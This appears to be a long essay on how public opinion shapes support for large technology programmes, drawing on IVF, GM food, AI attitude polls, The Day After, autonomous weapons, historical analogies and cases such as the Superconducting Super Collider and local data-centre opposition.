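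These polls can't show how much the first IVF birth changed opinion, because Harris and Gallup asked different questions nine years apart, and Gallup's interviews took place amid happy publicity about a healthy baby. Public acceptance also did not lead to a large programme. Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund the pioneers in 1971, and the US government largely stayed out of IVF research even after the public came to approve of the treatment.

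Farmers and seed companies gained most from genetically modified soya, while IVF gave childless couples a baby, a benefit everyone could understand. The officials who vouched for the soya had just lost credibility over BSE, whereas couples considering IVF heard about it from doctors they had met. People who objected to IVF did not have to use it, but shoppers could not avoid soya that was not on the label.

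With only two cases and three large differences, it is impossible to say which difference mattered most, but the tomato purée offers a clue. Its lower price gave shoppers a visible benefit and its label let them refuse it, which helped it to sell for three years. Neither protected it once people distrusted the whole category, and supermarkets withdrew it in 1999, at the height of the wider controversy.

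### Does more knowledge bring more support?

Nick Allum and colleagues (2008) used 193 national surveys from 40 countries to test whether people oppose a technology because they don't understand it, as scientists and officials often assume. People who knew more science had slightly more favourable attitudes to it, but the average correlation was below 0.1, so knowledge accounted for less than 1% of the differences in attitude.

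A weak average effect can hide strong effects in opposite directions. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) used a large American survey and found that views on climate change, stem cell research and human evolution were more divided along political or religious lines among people with more education and scientific knowledge. They found little sign of this for nanotechnology or genetically modified food, which American parties had not turned into partisan issues.

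According to the Cultural Cognition Project, people with favourable attitudes to technology in general were more likely to have read about nanotechnology. This explains why Americans who told pollsters they knew a lot about nanotechnology were more favourable to it than others. Commentators wrongly assumed that knowledge had caused the support, so they expected support to grow with awareness.

Defenders of public education can reasonably reply that general science quizzes may test the wrong knowledge, and that some opposition seems to rest on misunderstanding. Jonathon McPhetres and colleagues (2019) found that students who learned the science behind genetically modified food over five weeks became more favourable to it and more willing to eat it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the most extreme opponents of such food scored lowest on a science test but rated their own understanding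 highest.

Information also seems to rarely drive people apart. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock (2020) gave Americans evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty in three large experiments. They found no group that reacted to unwelcome evidence by moving the other way. This seriously challenges the idea that people with opposing values usually polarise when they read the same facts, though nearly all of the participants already had a view on those subjects, unlike Kahan's.

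On balance, teaching people about a technology can change their attitudes when the lesson is specific and comes from someone they trust. But a government should not count on this to rescue a programme during a political fight, because opponents will be teaching people too.

People who are more familiar with AI are sometimes more afraid of it. In a YouGov poll of Americans, 63% of frequent users of AI tools were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late-2024 poll in which 36% of all respondents had this concern, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. Users may differ from non-users in age and interests, so AI use may not be the cause of their concern. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviews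 a wider range of surveys and finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic overall, but can be more worried about particular risks.

### How opinion on AI has moved

AI resembles modified soya in some ways and IVF in others. The Office for National Statistics (2026) found that 41% of British adults did not think AI could have a positive impact on their lives. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports a King's College London survey in which 48% of the public would rather avoid AI, which is difficult when employers, banks and search engines use it. But many people also choose to use AI, and YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of Britons do so every week.

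Good evidence of change over time is scarce. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, knew of no comprehensive, long-running tracker of American attitudes to AI. The best substitute is a question that pollsters have repeated in the same words. In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, reused a question from a 2018 survey to ask Americans whether AI "requires careful management". *Preliminary Survey Results*, by Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, compares the results of the two surveys. The table adds several other series, including YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), its surveys of feelings about AI (2025 and 2026), and Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026).

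| Question | Earlier | Later | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI requires careful management (US) | 83%, 2018 | 91%, 2023 | Dreksler and colleagues |
| The same question, "totally agree" only | 52%, 2018 | 71%, 2023 | Dreksler and colleagues |
| More concerned than excited about AI (US) | 38%, December 2022 | 52%, August 2023 | Dreksler and colleagues |
| Worried about automation of own type of work (US) | 23%, 2021 | 31%, early 2025 | Dreksler and colleagues |
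| Concerned that AI will end the human race (US) | 46%, April 2023 | 43%, November 2023 | YouGov |
| "Cautious" about advances in AI (US) | 54%, March 2025 | 54%, spring 2026 | YouGov |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Britain) | 46%, 2023 | 38%, 2026 | Ipsos |

American support for careful management grew mainly in intensity. Most Americans already agreed in 2018, so the total had little room to grow, but the share who totally agreed rose by 19 points. The researchers acknowledge that the statement invites agreement. Because the wording stayed the same, agreement bias should have affected both surveys about equally, which makes the rise more informative than the 91%. Similarly, the share of Europeans who totally agreed rose from 53% in 2017 to 68% in 2023, although the earlier question covered robots as well as AI.

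A majority came to be more concerned than excited about AI between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known. The change looks like the effect of a shock, and it lasted. In Pew Research Center's June 2025 survey, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited.

Fear for humanity's survival has changed less steadily. Reuters/Ipsos asked Americans about AI endangering humankind in August 2025 and October 2026, and the results were almost the same, with 62% of voters worried in the later poll. Several prominent people in the industry had publicly warned about the technology between the two polls. In Britain, YouGov has asked people since 2016 to pick up to three likely causes of human extinction. Only 5% chose robots or AI in the first survey, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt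 increase in the number who see artificial* (2023) reports that the share then jumped by ten points after six years of tracking. In autumn 2026, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported that worry was growing after another week of warnings.

People can become more worried about a technology without it becoming more *salient* to them. When YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* asked Britons in 2023 what first came to mind about AI, 18% thought of risks to humanity's survival and 50% thought of everyday effects, such as those on jobs. These figures had barely changed since an earlier survey. In June 2026, the ONS found that people most often named the cost of living, the health service and the economy as important issues for the country.

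LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports a September 2026 Opinium poll in which almost one in four adults said they had cut back on AI or stopped using it because of the warnings, though most of them had only cut back. The true effect is probably smaller, because people are poor judges of why they changed a habit, and a question that mentions the warnings suggests that reason to them.

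*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 Americans in October 2025. When asked to rate AI on five-category scales, 49% put its risk to society in the top two categories, while 26% rated its benefits that high and 24% rated the risk to themselves that high. People aged 18 to 25 were the most likely to see a high risk to society, at 57%, compared with 44% of those over 64. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that fear comes from unfamiliarity. The answers on funding matter most for a building programme. While 61% supported research involving AI, only 46% supported federal funding for it.

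Eom and colleagues found almost no difference between the parties in how risky people thought AI was for society. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes research on reasoning and decisions, also found in October 2025 that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. By September 2026 there were signs of a split. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* puts the share of liberals concerned that AI might end humanity at 61%, up from 42% in 2023, and the share of conservatives at 44%, compared with 45% in 2023.

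President Trump's resistance to a slowdown is a plausible reason for the change, because it gave voters an elite cue that they had lacked on nanotechnology. Falling trust in the government could have had the same effect, since Pew Research Center had already found in 2025 that the parties differed widely in whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI. The poll can't separate these explanations, and it concerns only one question about extinction. Other worries about AI may not have divided people in the same way.

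Nearly all these results come from *repeated cross-sections*, surveys that put the same question to a new sample each time. They measure the net change in a population but not how many individuals changed their minds. The fall from 46% to 43% on YouGov's question about extinction could mean that three people in a hundred stopped worrying, or that 20 stopped and 17 others started. Some of the apparent change among liberals could also come from already worried people who began to call themselves liberal.

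Researchers can tell these possibilities apart with a *panel* survey, which questions the same people again. However, some participants drop out over time, and taking part may make those who stay think more about the subject. The 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI included 775 Americans who had also taken part in 2018. The researchers left comparing these people's answers for a later report, so the rise from 83% to 91% does not show how firmly any of them held their views.

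## Whether films, stories and historical comparisons change support

When people say that a film or a historical comparison changed support for a technology, they may mean that it drew attention to an issue, changed which side people took, or changed what officials thought was possible. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to mobilise the public over the risks of AI, does not separate these claims. It credits *The Day After*, a 1983 American television film about nuclear war, with raising the salience of the issue and with affecting public opinion and policy. Researchers who studied the film closely at the time found that it drew attention to nuclear war and made people expect such a war to be even worse, but they found little sign that it changed which policies people wanted.

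### Before and after *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the television network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the Kansas City area and what happens to the survivors. Overpeck (2012), in *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*, puts the audience at about 100 million, or 62% of the households watching television at that hour. Campaigners for a nuclear freeze, a halt to the arms race by both superpowers, organised viewing parties to recruit supporters. Conservatives feared that the film would frighten viewers into opposing nuclear deterrence.

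Because ABC announced the film well in advance, researchers could question people before they saw it. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Nuclear war became more salient to the whole sample, including those who had not watched, so the publicity and controversy probably caused much of the increase. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed dozens of studies of the film and also found that people spent more time thinking about nuclear war after the broadcast, but the effect faded after several weeks.

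Miller and Quarles (1984), in *Dramatic Television and Agenda Setting*, interviewed 92 adults in Knoxville, Tennessee, before the film was broadcast and 232 afterwards. Watching it made people more likely to name nuclear issues as a main concern, but viewers did not give nuclear war more importance relative to inflation, unemployment, crime and American military involvement abroad. With so few interviews beforehand, the researchers could have missed a modest shift, but campaigners should not assume that a widely discussed film will raise its subject among voters' priorities.

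The evidence on opinion is more consistent. Fiske cites 14 papers that found no effect on people's preferred nuclear policies. Some surveyed a single class of students and others a national sample, minutes to months after the broadcast. For *Before and After The Day After* (1986), Crossen, Smith and colleagues ran random nationwide telephone surveys before and after the film on the evening it aired. Views on armaments and nuclear war changed little. To the researchers' surprise, the film helped President Reagan, whose policies the freeze campaign opposed. This may be because his Secretary of State, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and told viewers that avoiding nuclear war was already the basis of American policy.

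Small samples can't rule out a shift of two or three points, but someone would probably have detected a large one.

The film did change what people expected a nuclear war to be like. According to Fiske, they became more pessimistic about shelters, food, medical care and their own survival. Schofield and Pavelchak found that people also felt less able to help prevent a war, yet were more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities. Fiske's review, however, found no change in people's sense of political influence. She also notes that people who contacted antinuclear groups after the film mostly wanted information.

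### Why attention can rise while opinion stays the same

By 1983 most Americans already held many of the views that campaigners hoped the film would teach them. About 77% supported a nuclear freeze by both superpowers, according to Fiske. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* cites a Gallup poll from the time of the broadcast in which 69% rated their chance of surviving a nuclear war as "poor". The film made a danger these people already feared more vivid, and it did not argue for any particular policy.

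Attention can also strengthen opposing views. Fiske explains that when people think about an issue more, they usually become more convinced of what they already believed. Overpeck describes a television news programme that followed two families. The Levys, who favoured deterrence, dismissed the film as propaganda, while the Bartons, who favoured the freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency. If both families became surer of their views, a poll asking whether they supported the freeze would show no change.

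Political pressure can grow even when the level of support in polls stays the same. Suppose that 77 out of 100 voters support a freeze, but only five of them think about it in a typical week. If a film raises that to 30 without changing anyone's view, the next poll will still show 77% support, but a legislator may receive many more letters. The extra attention may last only a few weeks, so the letters will matter most if a vote is due soon, and a large programme that needs money every year for a decade can't rely on them.

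### Science fiction and autonomous weapons

Fiction might have more influence on attitudes to a technology that people know mainly from films. Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested fiction's influence in a 2018 study of 1,000 Americans, which they described for the politics site Good Authority. They varied whether the questions called the weapons "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample got this question before the ones about weapons, to remind them of science fiction, and the other half got it afterwards.

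Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons, and the reminder made the most avid viewers even more opposed.

This is good evidence that a frightening name does not create opposition by itself, but weaker evidence about the effect of films. Young and Carpenter could randomly assign the label and the order of the questions, but not whether people had grown up watching *The Terminator*. Science-fiction fans may differ from other people in ways that affect their views on weapons, and reading a list of film titles is a much weaker stimulus than watching a film.

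In an experiment by the psychologist Markus Appel and his colleagues, some participants watched a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role, and others watched a different film. Those who saw the robot film understood humanoid robots more clearly afterwards. People can therefore learn from a film what a new technology is, which may matter when they later decide whether they want it.

Reasons seem to affect opinion more than names do. Another political scientist, Michael Horowitz, found that support for autonomous weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary (*Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). Carpenter objected that every scenario he added favoured the weapons, and none showed them malfunctioning or slaughtering civilians (*How Not to Measure the Public Conscience*, Duck of Minerva, 2016). Her objection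 is a good reason not to treat his higher figures as the public's real view, but it does not undermine his main finding that support depends partly on the circumstances people have in mind.

The "killer robots" label may have helped the campaign through media coverage. Carpenter thought it had affected that coverage even though it had not changed public opinion, much as the publicity around *The Day After* drew attention to nuclear war.

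A more recent survey suggests that killer robots are only a small part of how people think about military AI. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analysed answers from 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States and China. The best predictor of support for military AI was whether people thought AI in general was beneficial. Moral opposition to machines making life-and-death decisions mattered mainly for attitudes to fully autonomous lethal force, the least popular use in every country. These are correlations, but they give campaigners reason to doubt that fear of killer robots will turn people against military AI as a whole.

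### What officials think possible

A story could affect policy by influencing one president, even if it doesn't change public opinion. In June 1983 Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war. The Bulwark reports that he asked his security officials whether this was realistic, and that the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff told him the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on protecting government computers. The film prompted him to ask, but the officials who answered knew about the weakness and might have obtained a directive without the film.

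Historians disagree about how *The Day After* affected Reagan. He saw the film more than a month before the public did and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed" and that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent (quoted in Mental Floss). Craig (2023), in a work also titled *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led Reagan to starkly reverse his rhetoric and policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on foreign policy, since Reagan still insisted on placing new missiles in Europe.

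Reagan did give a more conciliatory speech about the Soviet Union in January 1984. But the previous autumn the Soviet Union had also shot down a Korean airliner and a NATO exercise had alarmed Moscow, so it is impossible to isolate the film's contribution. His diary suggests that he, like the Levys, interpreted the film in line with what he already believed.

Specialists use fiction as well. Paul Scharre, who had worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, wrote that the *Terminator* films had a striking influence on debate about these weapons (quoted by ICDS, an Estonian research centre, in 2018). Carpenter's *Friday Nerd Blegging* suggests a more modest role, that jokes about science fiction can ease tension between officials and campaigners who disagree. Neither observation shows that a film changed a decision.

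Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim (2009) studied *sociotechnical imaginaries* rather than individual stories. They used the term for a picture of a good society that people in a country share and that influences which scientific and technological projects the country pursues and how. They compared nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, using each country's policies, official statements and public controversies.

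They argued that American officials saw the atom as a danger that a responsible state had to contain. South Korean officials saw it as a means of national development that would give a poor country energy, industry and technological independence. The two countries therefore reacted differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In the United States, the accidents cast doubt on whether regulators could contain the danger, while the South Korean government kept expanding nuclear power as part of building the nation.

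The comparison shows that officials can attach very different purposes to the same machine, but not how much those purposes caused the difference in policy. South Korea also had hardly any oil of its own, a state-owned electricity company and, until 1987, an authoritarian government that could suppress protest. The United States had private utilities and plenty of coal. Any of these differences could have caused much of the difference in policy.

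Researchers also risk circular reasoning if they infer an imaginary from a government's nuclear policy and then use it to explain that policy. Speeches are uncertain evidence too, because officials may talk about national development to justify a decision they made for other reasons. A stronger test would need evidence of officials' beliefs from before the decision, and would ideally compare two groups with similar interests but different ideas about the technology.

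### Historical comparisons as arguments

Historical comparisons give people an idea of what a new programme should look like, and can influence them without their noticing. In 1981 the psychologist Thomas Gilovich gave students a fictional crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small country. One version had details that recalled the Second World War, such as refugees in boxcars, and another had details that recalled Vietnam, such as refugees in small boats. The details had no bearing on what the United States should do, but students who read the Second World War version recommended more forceful intervention.

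Officials also reason by historical comparison. In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong argued that when American officials decided to escalate the Vietnam War in 1965, they used comparisons with the Korean War and the appeasement of Hitler to work out what to do, as well as to persuade others. The comparisons people make for an AI programme imply different answers to some basic questions about it.

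| Comparison | Secrecy | Urgency | Rivals | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Almost total | A wartime emergency | An enemy that might build it first | The state, with companies as contractors |
| Apollo programme | Mostly open, with launches on television | A public deadline at the end of the 1960s | The Soviet Union, in a contest for prestige | A civilian state agency, with companies as contractors |
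| CERN | Little, since it publishes its results | No emergency, and work over decades | Countries that might compete become partners | Member states jointly |
| Race with China | Enough to keep key technology from China | High, because second place means defeat | One hostile state | Not specified |

The Manhattan Project made something that nobody could buy elsewhere, and it had a clear test of success, the explosion in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. Companies already own and sell the leading AI systems, so a government could not start from scratch in secret. It would have to buy their work, direct it or take it over. There is also no agreed test for AGI that would show managers when they had finished. People who make the comparison seldom mention one warning from it, which is that the project carried on even though Allied investigators had evidence by the end of 1944 that Germany was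 nowhere near a bomb.

Apollo is a more attractive comparison for anyone who wants an open programme, and its goal was equally clear. That goal seemed achievable partly because enthusiasts had spent the 1950s presenting space travel as practical. But a failed Moon mission endangered mainly the astronauts, and the danger was over once they returned safely to Earth. An advanced AI system could harm people who had no part in building it, and most of the danger might come after the engineers had succeeded.

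CERN shows that states can share an expensive laboratory for decades. Its founding convention excludes military work and requires CERN to make its results generally available. Member states can accept these terms because a discovery in particle physics rarely gives one of them a quick military or commercial advantage. Advanced AI could give a state both, and publishing everything could spread dangerous capabilities. A joint AI laboratory that kept its most important results secret would lack the openness that is part of CERN's appeal.

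The phrase "a race with China" doesn't describe an organisation, so people can use it to argue for subsidies, looser regulation or a state takeover. It implies a finish line and a single winner, but an AI system that escaped human control or helped terrorists make a weapon might harm both countries, whichever had built it. The two governments' planned channel for reporting incidents makes sense only if they share some dangers. The word "race" also makes it harder to see a joint slowdown as anything but losing.

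Neither the Manhattan Project nor Apollo was a programme to make a technology safe. A politician who compares a new programme to them can convincingly promise speed, money and determination, but needs a separate argument that the result would be safe.

### Experiments with messages about AI

Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI were most likely to make people act, for instance by signing a petition. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages on six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest and those about children also did well, while messages about risks to human existence came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth out of six.

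This method compares messages only with each other, so some theme has to come last even if every message works. The researchers did not measure whether anyone's opinion changed or whether anyone signed anything. With only three messages per theme, one poor example can distort a theme's average. A message about AI as a therapist lowered the average for mental health, and without it the theme scored about zero, the middle of the scale.

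Even the success of the jobs messages is less useful to campaigners than it looks. In the researchers' focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw the threat to those jobs as political, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public and hope that everyday worries will create demand for wider regulation, but they did not test whether this happens.

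Warnings about catastrophe can change what people worry about even when other warnings are more compelling. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in which a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present harms, which still worried them more.

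Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe tested messages about an AI race with China in their 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults. They told all respondents that an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read an article urging the United States to stay ahead, while others read that a race could lead to war or that AI should benefit all of humanity. On average, respondents mildly agreed with both spending more on military AI and cooperating with China. Those who had read about the risk of war agreed more strongly with cooperation than with military spending.

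That suggests that people who accept that there is a race don't necessarily want to win it regardless of the consequences. But AI and relations with China have both changed a great deal since 2018, and a respondent who reads one short article in a survey doesn't hear the reply a rival politician would soon make. None of these three teams tested the comparison with the Manhattan Project, so their results can't show whether using that name would increase support for a programme.

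## How opinion reaches budgets, votes and building sites

Public opinion affects a programme only if it gives someone with power over it a reason to act. Voters can replace the politicians in charge, and politicians can change course to avoid this. A small group that cares intensely can lobby, opponents can go to court, and residents can refuse to have a site near them. Some of these routes need millions of people to care but others need only a few hundred, so opposition can stop a programme even when most of the country cares little about the issue.

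### Who has to care, and how much

A programme must be more salient to sway an election than to influence policy in other ways. Voters must know where the candidates stand on it, the candidates must differ, and enough people must care about it more than about prices, health care or the party they usually support. An AI inspectorate would rarely meet all these conditions, because voters weigh all of a candidate's positions together.

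Legislators can respond to opinion long before an election. In *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990), R. Douglas Arnold argued that members of Congress consider how a future opponent could use each of their votes against them. This leads them to consider views that people barely hold today but might hold strongly after seeing an advertisement. The issue need not be salient yet, but it must be easy to explain. A cost overrun is easier to explain than a containment standard for AI. Legislators also have to estimate what voters would think, and their estimates are often wrong.

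An organised minority can influence policy even if only its own members care strongly about the issue. Cancelling a billion-dollar project saves the average American taxpayer a few dollars, but a contractor or a laboratory town may lose its main source of income. So the contractor will hire lobbyists, while most taxpayers will never write to Congress about it. This favours programmes that build things over control programmes, which create few contracts or jobs.

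In court, a few plaintiffs can stop a project that most people support if they have a legal ground, the right to sue and money for lawyers. In December 2015, the Supreme Court of Hawaii cancelled the construction permit for the Thirty Meter Telescope on Mauna Kea, a mountain sacred to many Native Hawaiians, because a state board had approved the permit before holding the hearing that opponents had requested. Most statewide polls had found more supporters than opponents. The board granted a new permit and the court upheld it in 2018, but protesters blocked the road in 2019 and kept construction from starting. Opponents may have a similar chance with regulators that are legally required to hold hearings and answer objections.

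Public opinion can act through local consent when a town controls something the programme needs, such as planning permission. The issue then has to be highly salient only in that town, as it was near some planned missile sites in the late 1960s. Local opposition may do little more than delay a programme that can move elsewhere, but it is a much greater threat to one that needs dozens of sites or a site with rare geology.

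### The thermostatic model

Support for more spending can fall simply because the government has provided more. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, built a model of this *thermostatic response*, the public's tendency to want less of a policy as more of it is supplied, and more as it is cut. Its central equation is:

`R = P* − P`

Here `P*` is the level of policy the public wants and `P` is the level the government supplies. The difference, `R`, is the public's *relative preference*, which pollsters measure when they ask whether the government spends too much or too little. With Δ standing for the change from one year to the next, the model becomes:

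`ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP`

Politicians may then respond. In later work, Wlezien and the political scientist Stuart Soroka related each year's policy change to the previous year's relative preference. Leaving out their separate term for the party in power, the relationship is:

`ΔP(t) = a + b × R(t−1)`

The number `b` measures how strongly politicians respond to the public, and is zero if they ignore public opinion. The number `a` covers changes that would have happened anyway.

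The following example uses invented numbers. The public always wants a programme of $6 billion a year. Politicians close half the gap each year, so `b` is 0.5 and `a` is zero. In year 3, a cost overrun adds another $2.5 billion to the budget.

| Year | Wanted (`P*`) | Supplied (`P`) | Relative preference (`R`) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: launch | 6 | 2 | +4 |
| 1: growth | 6 | 4 | +2 |
| 2: growth | 6 | 5 | +1 |
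| 3: growth and overrun | 6 | 8 | −2 |
| 4: cut | 6 | 7 | −1 |

The public wants as much of the programme in year 3 as it did at the launch, although `R` falls from +4 to −2 over that time. A newspaper could easily report this fall as the public turning against the programme, but in year 3 people want a cut of a quarter, not cancellation. An accident that made people want only 3 billion in year 2 would also produce an `R` of −2. A poll asking only about "too much" or "too little" therefore can't show whether people want less of the programme than they did at the launch.

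People don't have a budget figure in mind, and Wlezien called the idea that they do close to absurd. He measured `R` as the percentage of Americans who said the government spent too little on something minus the percentage who said it spent too much. From 1977 to 1991, each 1% real increase in the money Congress approved for defence went with a 2.7-point fall in `R`, after he allowed for changes in Americans' dislike of the Soviet Union. For social programmes, a 1% increase in the total went with a fall of only 0.18 points. Fifteen years is a short series, but the defence result held when he left out the two years with the largest increases.

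The defence result is surprising because most people know very little about budgets. In the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left*, Soroka accepts that much of the public is uninformed but argues that its preferences as a whole often respond sensibly to policy. One explanation is that people learn the general direction of spending from the news. Wlezien found that the public reacted to Congress's decisions, which journalists report, rather than to the spending that followed.

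The model worked less well for space exploration. Wlezien attributed this to people learning little about policy on matters they consider unimportant. A new AI agency would probably be more like space than defence in this respect, at least until something drew public attention to it. Its sponsors should not expect the public to notice a budget increase, or to demand more money after a cut.

### How often policy follows opinion

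Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) identified 357 cases between 1935 and 1979 in which American opinion on a policy had shifted by at least six percentage points. Over roughly the following year, the policy stayed the same in a third of these cases. When it did change, it moved in the same direction as opinion 66% of the time, and more often when the shift was large or the issue salient. Chance would produce agreement about half the time, so opinion seems to influence policy, but much of what happens to policy remains unexplained. Politicians may also have caused some of the shifts in opinion.

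The sociologist Paul Burstein (2003) reviewed 30 studies and concluded that opinion affected policy in about three-quarters of the tests they contained. The effect was stronger on salient issues and persisted when researchers accounted for interest groups. But in 2006 he argued that such estimates were too high, because researchers study issues that pollsters ask about, and pollsters ask about issues that people care about. Congress decides many questions that no pollster has ever asked about. The findings are therefore a poor guide to how legislators would treat an obscure budget line for AI testing.

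Gilens and Page (2014) compared policy outcomes with the views of middle-income and affluent Americans on 1,779 proposals from 1981 to 2002. Middle-income views seemed to predict policy when considered alone, but they had almost no independent effect once the analysis included the views of affluent people and organised interest groups, both of which had substantial effects.

Peter Enns (2015) pointed out that Americans with average incomes may still often get the policies they prefer, because richer people want them too. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle group 47%. Gilens replied that the groups differed only slightly in many of those cases, and that middle-income people had little influence when the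 groups clearly differed.

The critics are right that the data make it hard to separate two groups that agree so often. Their objection is weaker against the finding about interest groups, because Gilens and Page found that these groups' positions were almost unrelated to the average citizen's. Who lobbies for a large programme may therefore matter more than whether public support is 55% or 65%.

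### Does NASA's budget follow public support?

The General Social Survey has asked Americans about spending on space since 1973. The Space Review's *Having their Moon Pies and eating them, too* compares the answers with NASA's budget up to 2008, using two measures of spending. Funding responded to opinion on one measure but not on the other. This is weak evidence that the public influenced NASA's funding, because the result depends on the choice of measure and is based on at most 36 annual budgets.

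*NASA Funding in Congress* (2020), citing a 2011 study by Alan Steinberg, finds no clear evidence that members of Congress vote for more space spending because the public wants it. It also notes that most people have little idea how large NASA's budget is, so they can hardly punish a legislator for setting it too high or too low. Even Apollo was funded without steady majority support.

The mismatch is clearer in NASA's spending. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey about NASA's priorities, Americans ranked monitoring the climate and watching for dangerous asteroids far above sending astronauts to the Moon or Mars. Dreier (2018), of the Planetary Society, which campaigns for space exploration, observed that NASA's spending was roughly the reverse. Planetary defence, the part of NASA's work that best fits the definition of safety-focused, received $100 million that year, or about 0.5% of the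 budget.

Politicians can safely ignore what voters want if voters don't care enough about it, and an article in The Space Review applies this point to NASA. *The Next Frontier* (2026), a June poll by the consultancy Global Strategy Group, suggests a permissive consensus on space spending. Few voters thought the United States spent too much on space, and most were comfortable with the current level and hesitant to raise it. Yet by a wide margin they also said it was important to stay at the cutting edge of space exploration even if that cost more.

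### The Superconducting Super Collider

The Superconducting Super Collider lost its funding although few voters had a view on it. The project was to build a particle accelerator in an 87-kilometre underground ring to discover new particles. President Reagan approved it in 1987, and the government expected it to cost $4.4 billion.

About half the states competed for the site, which gave their members of Congress a reason to support the collider. In November 1988, the Department of Energy chose Ellis County, south of Dallas. The decision gave the Texas delegation more reason to defend the project but removed much of the losing states' reason to support it.

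The estimated cost rose to more than $8 billion in 1991 and about $11 billion in 1993. A redesign of the magnets that steer the particles caused some of the increase, and funding delays added more. The government had counted on foreign contributions, particularly from Japan, but most never came. Some physicists in other fields told Congress that the collider would take money from more useful and much cheaper research.

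By 1992, voters had become worried about the federal deficit. Ross Perot won 19% of the vote in that year's presidential election after a campaign that concentrated on it, and more than a hundred new members entered the House of Representatives the following January. They had promised to cut spending, and an expensive project in another state was easy to cut. In June 1993 the House voted by 280 to 150 to end the Superconducting Super Collider. The Senate tried to save it, but in October the House voted against it again by almost two to one. Congress then cancelled the collider, after about $2 billion had been spent and more than 20 kilometres of tunnel dug.

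Public opinion therefore influenced the collider's fate indirectly. The deficit was the main issue, and legislators could expect voters to reward a cut that hardly affected those voters. The day before the House vote in June, the same members had kept the planned space station by 216 votes to 215. The station was also over budget, but it had more contractors in more places, and its foreign partners had already committed money.

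The comparison between the station and the collider suggests why a costly programme concentrated in one place is vulnerable, even when no public movement opposes it. It does not prove that spreading the contracts saved the station, because the collider's managers had also placed contracts in many states, and a one-vote margin could have gone either way for any number of reasons.

### Opposition to data centres

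Many Americans who had no strong view on the collider would have noticed a proposal to build it near their homes. Data centres, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run AI, have become a local issue of this kind. The congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme for AI wanted long-term government contracts for data-centre companies, so the programme would depend on sites that residents can oppose.

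Opposition to local data centres grew quickly in 2026. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area in June and July, up from 49% in February and March. Strong opposition rose from 31% to 44%. The survey was largely a panel, and among the 1,241 people who answered both times, opposition rose by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9 to 16), according to the Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

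Views of AI in general hardly changed. The share expecting it to harm the United States over the next decade was 42% in the spring and 39% in the summer, and the share saying the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Both differences could be due to chance. The regulation question measures what people want relative to what the government has already done, so a new law could lower the figure even if people wanted as much regulation as before.

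Frequent users of AI were more optimistic about its effects on the country than people who never used it, but the two groups opposed local data centres about equally, at 60% and 64%. These figures suggest that many people judge data centres separately from AI itself. Opposition among Republicans rose from 39% to 54%. The survey didn't ask why, but opponents elsewhere usually mention electricity bills, water and noise.

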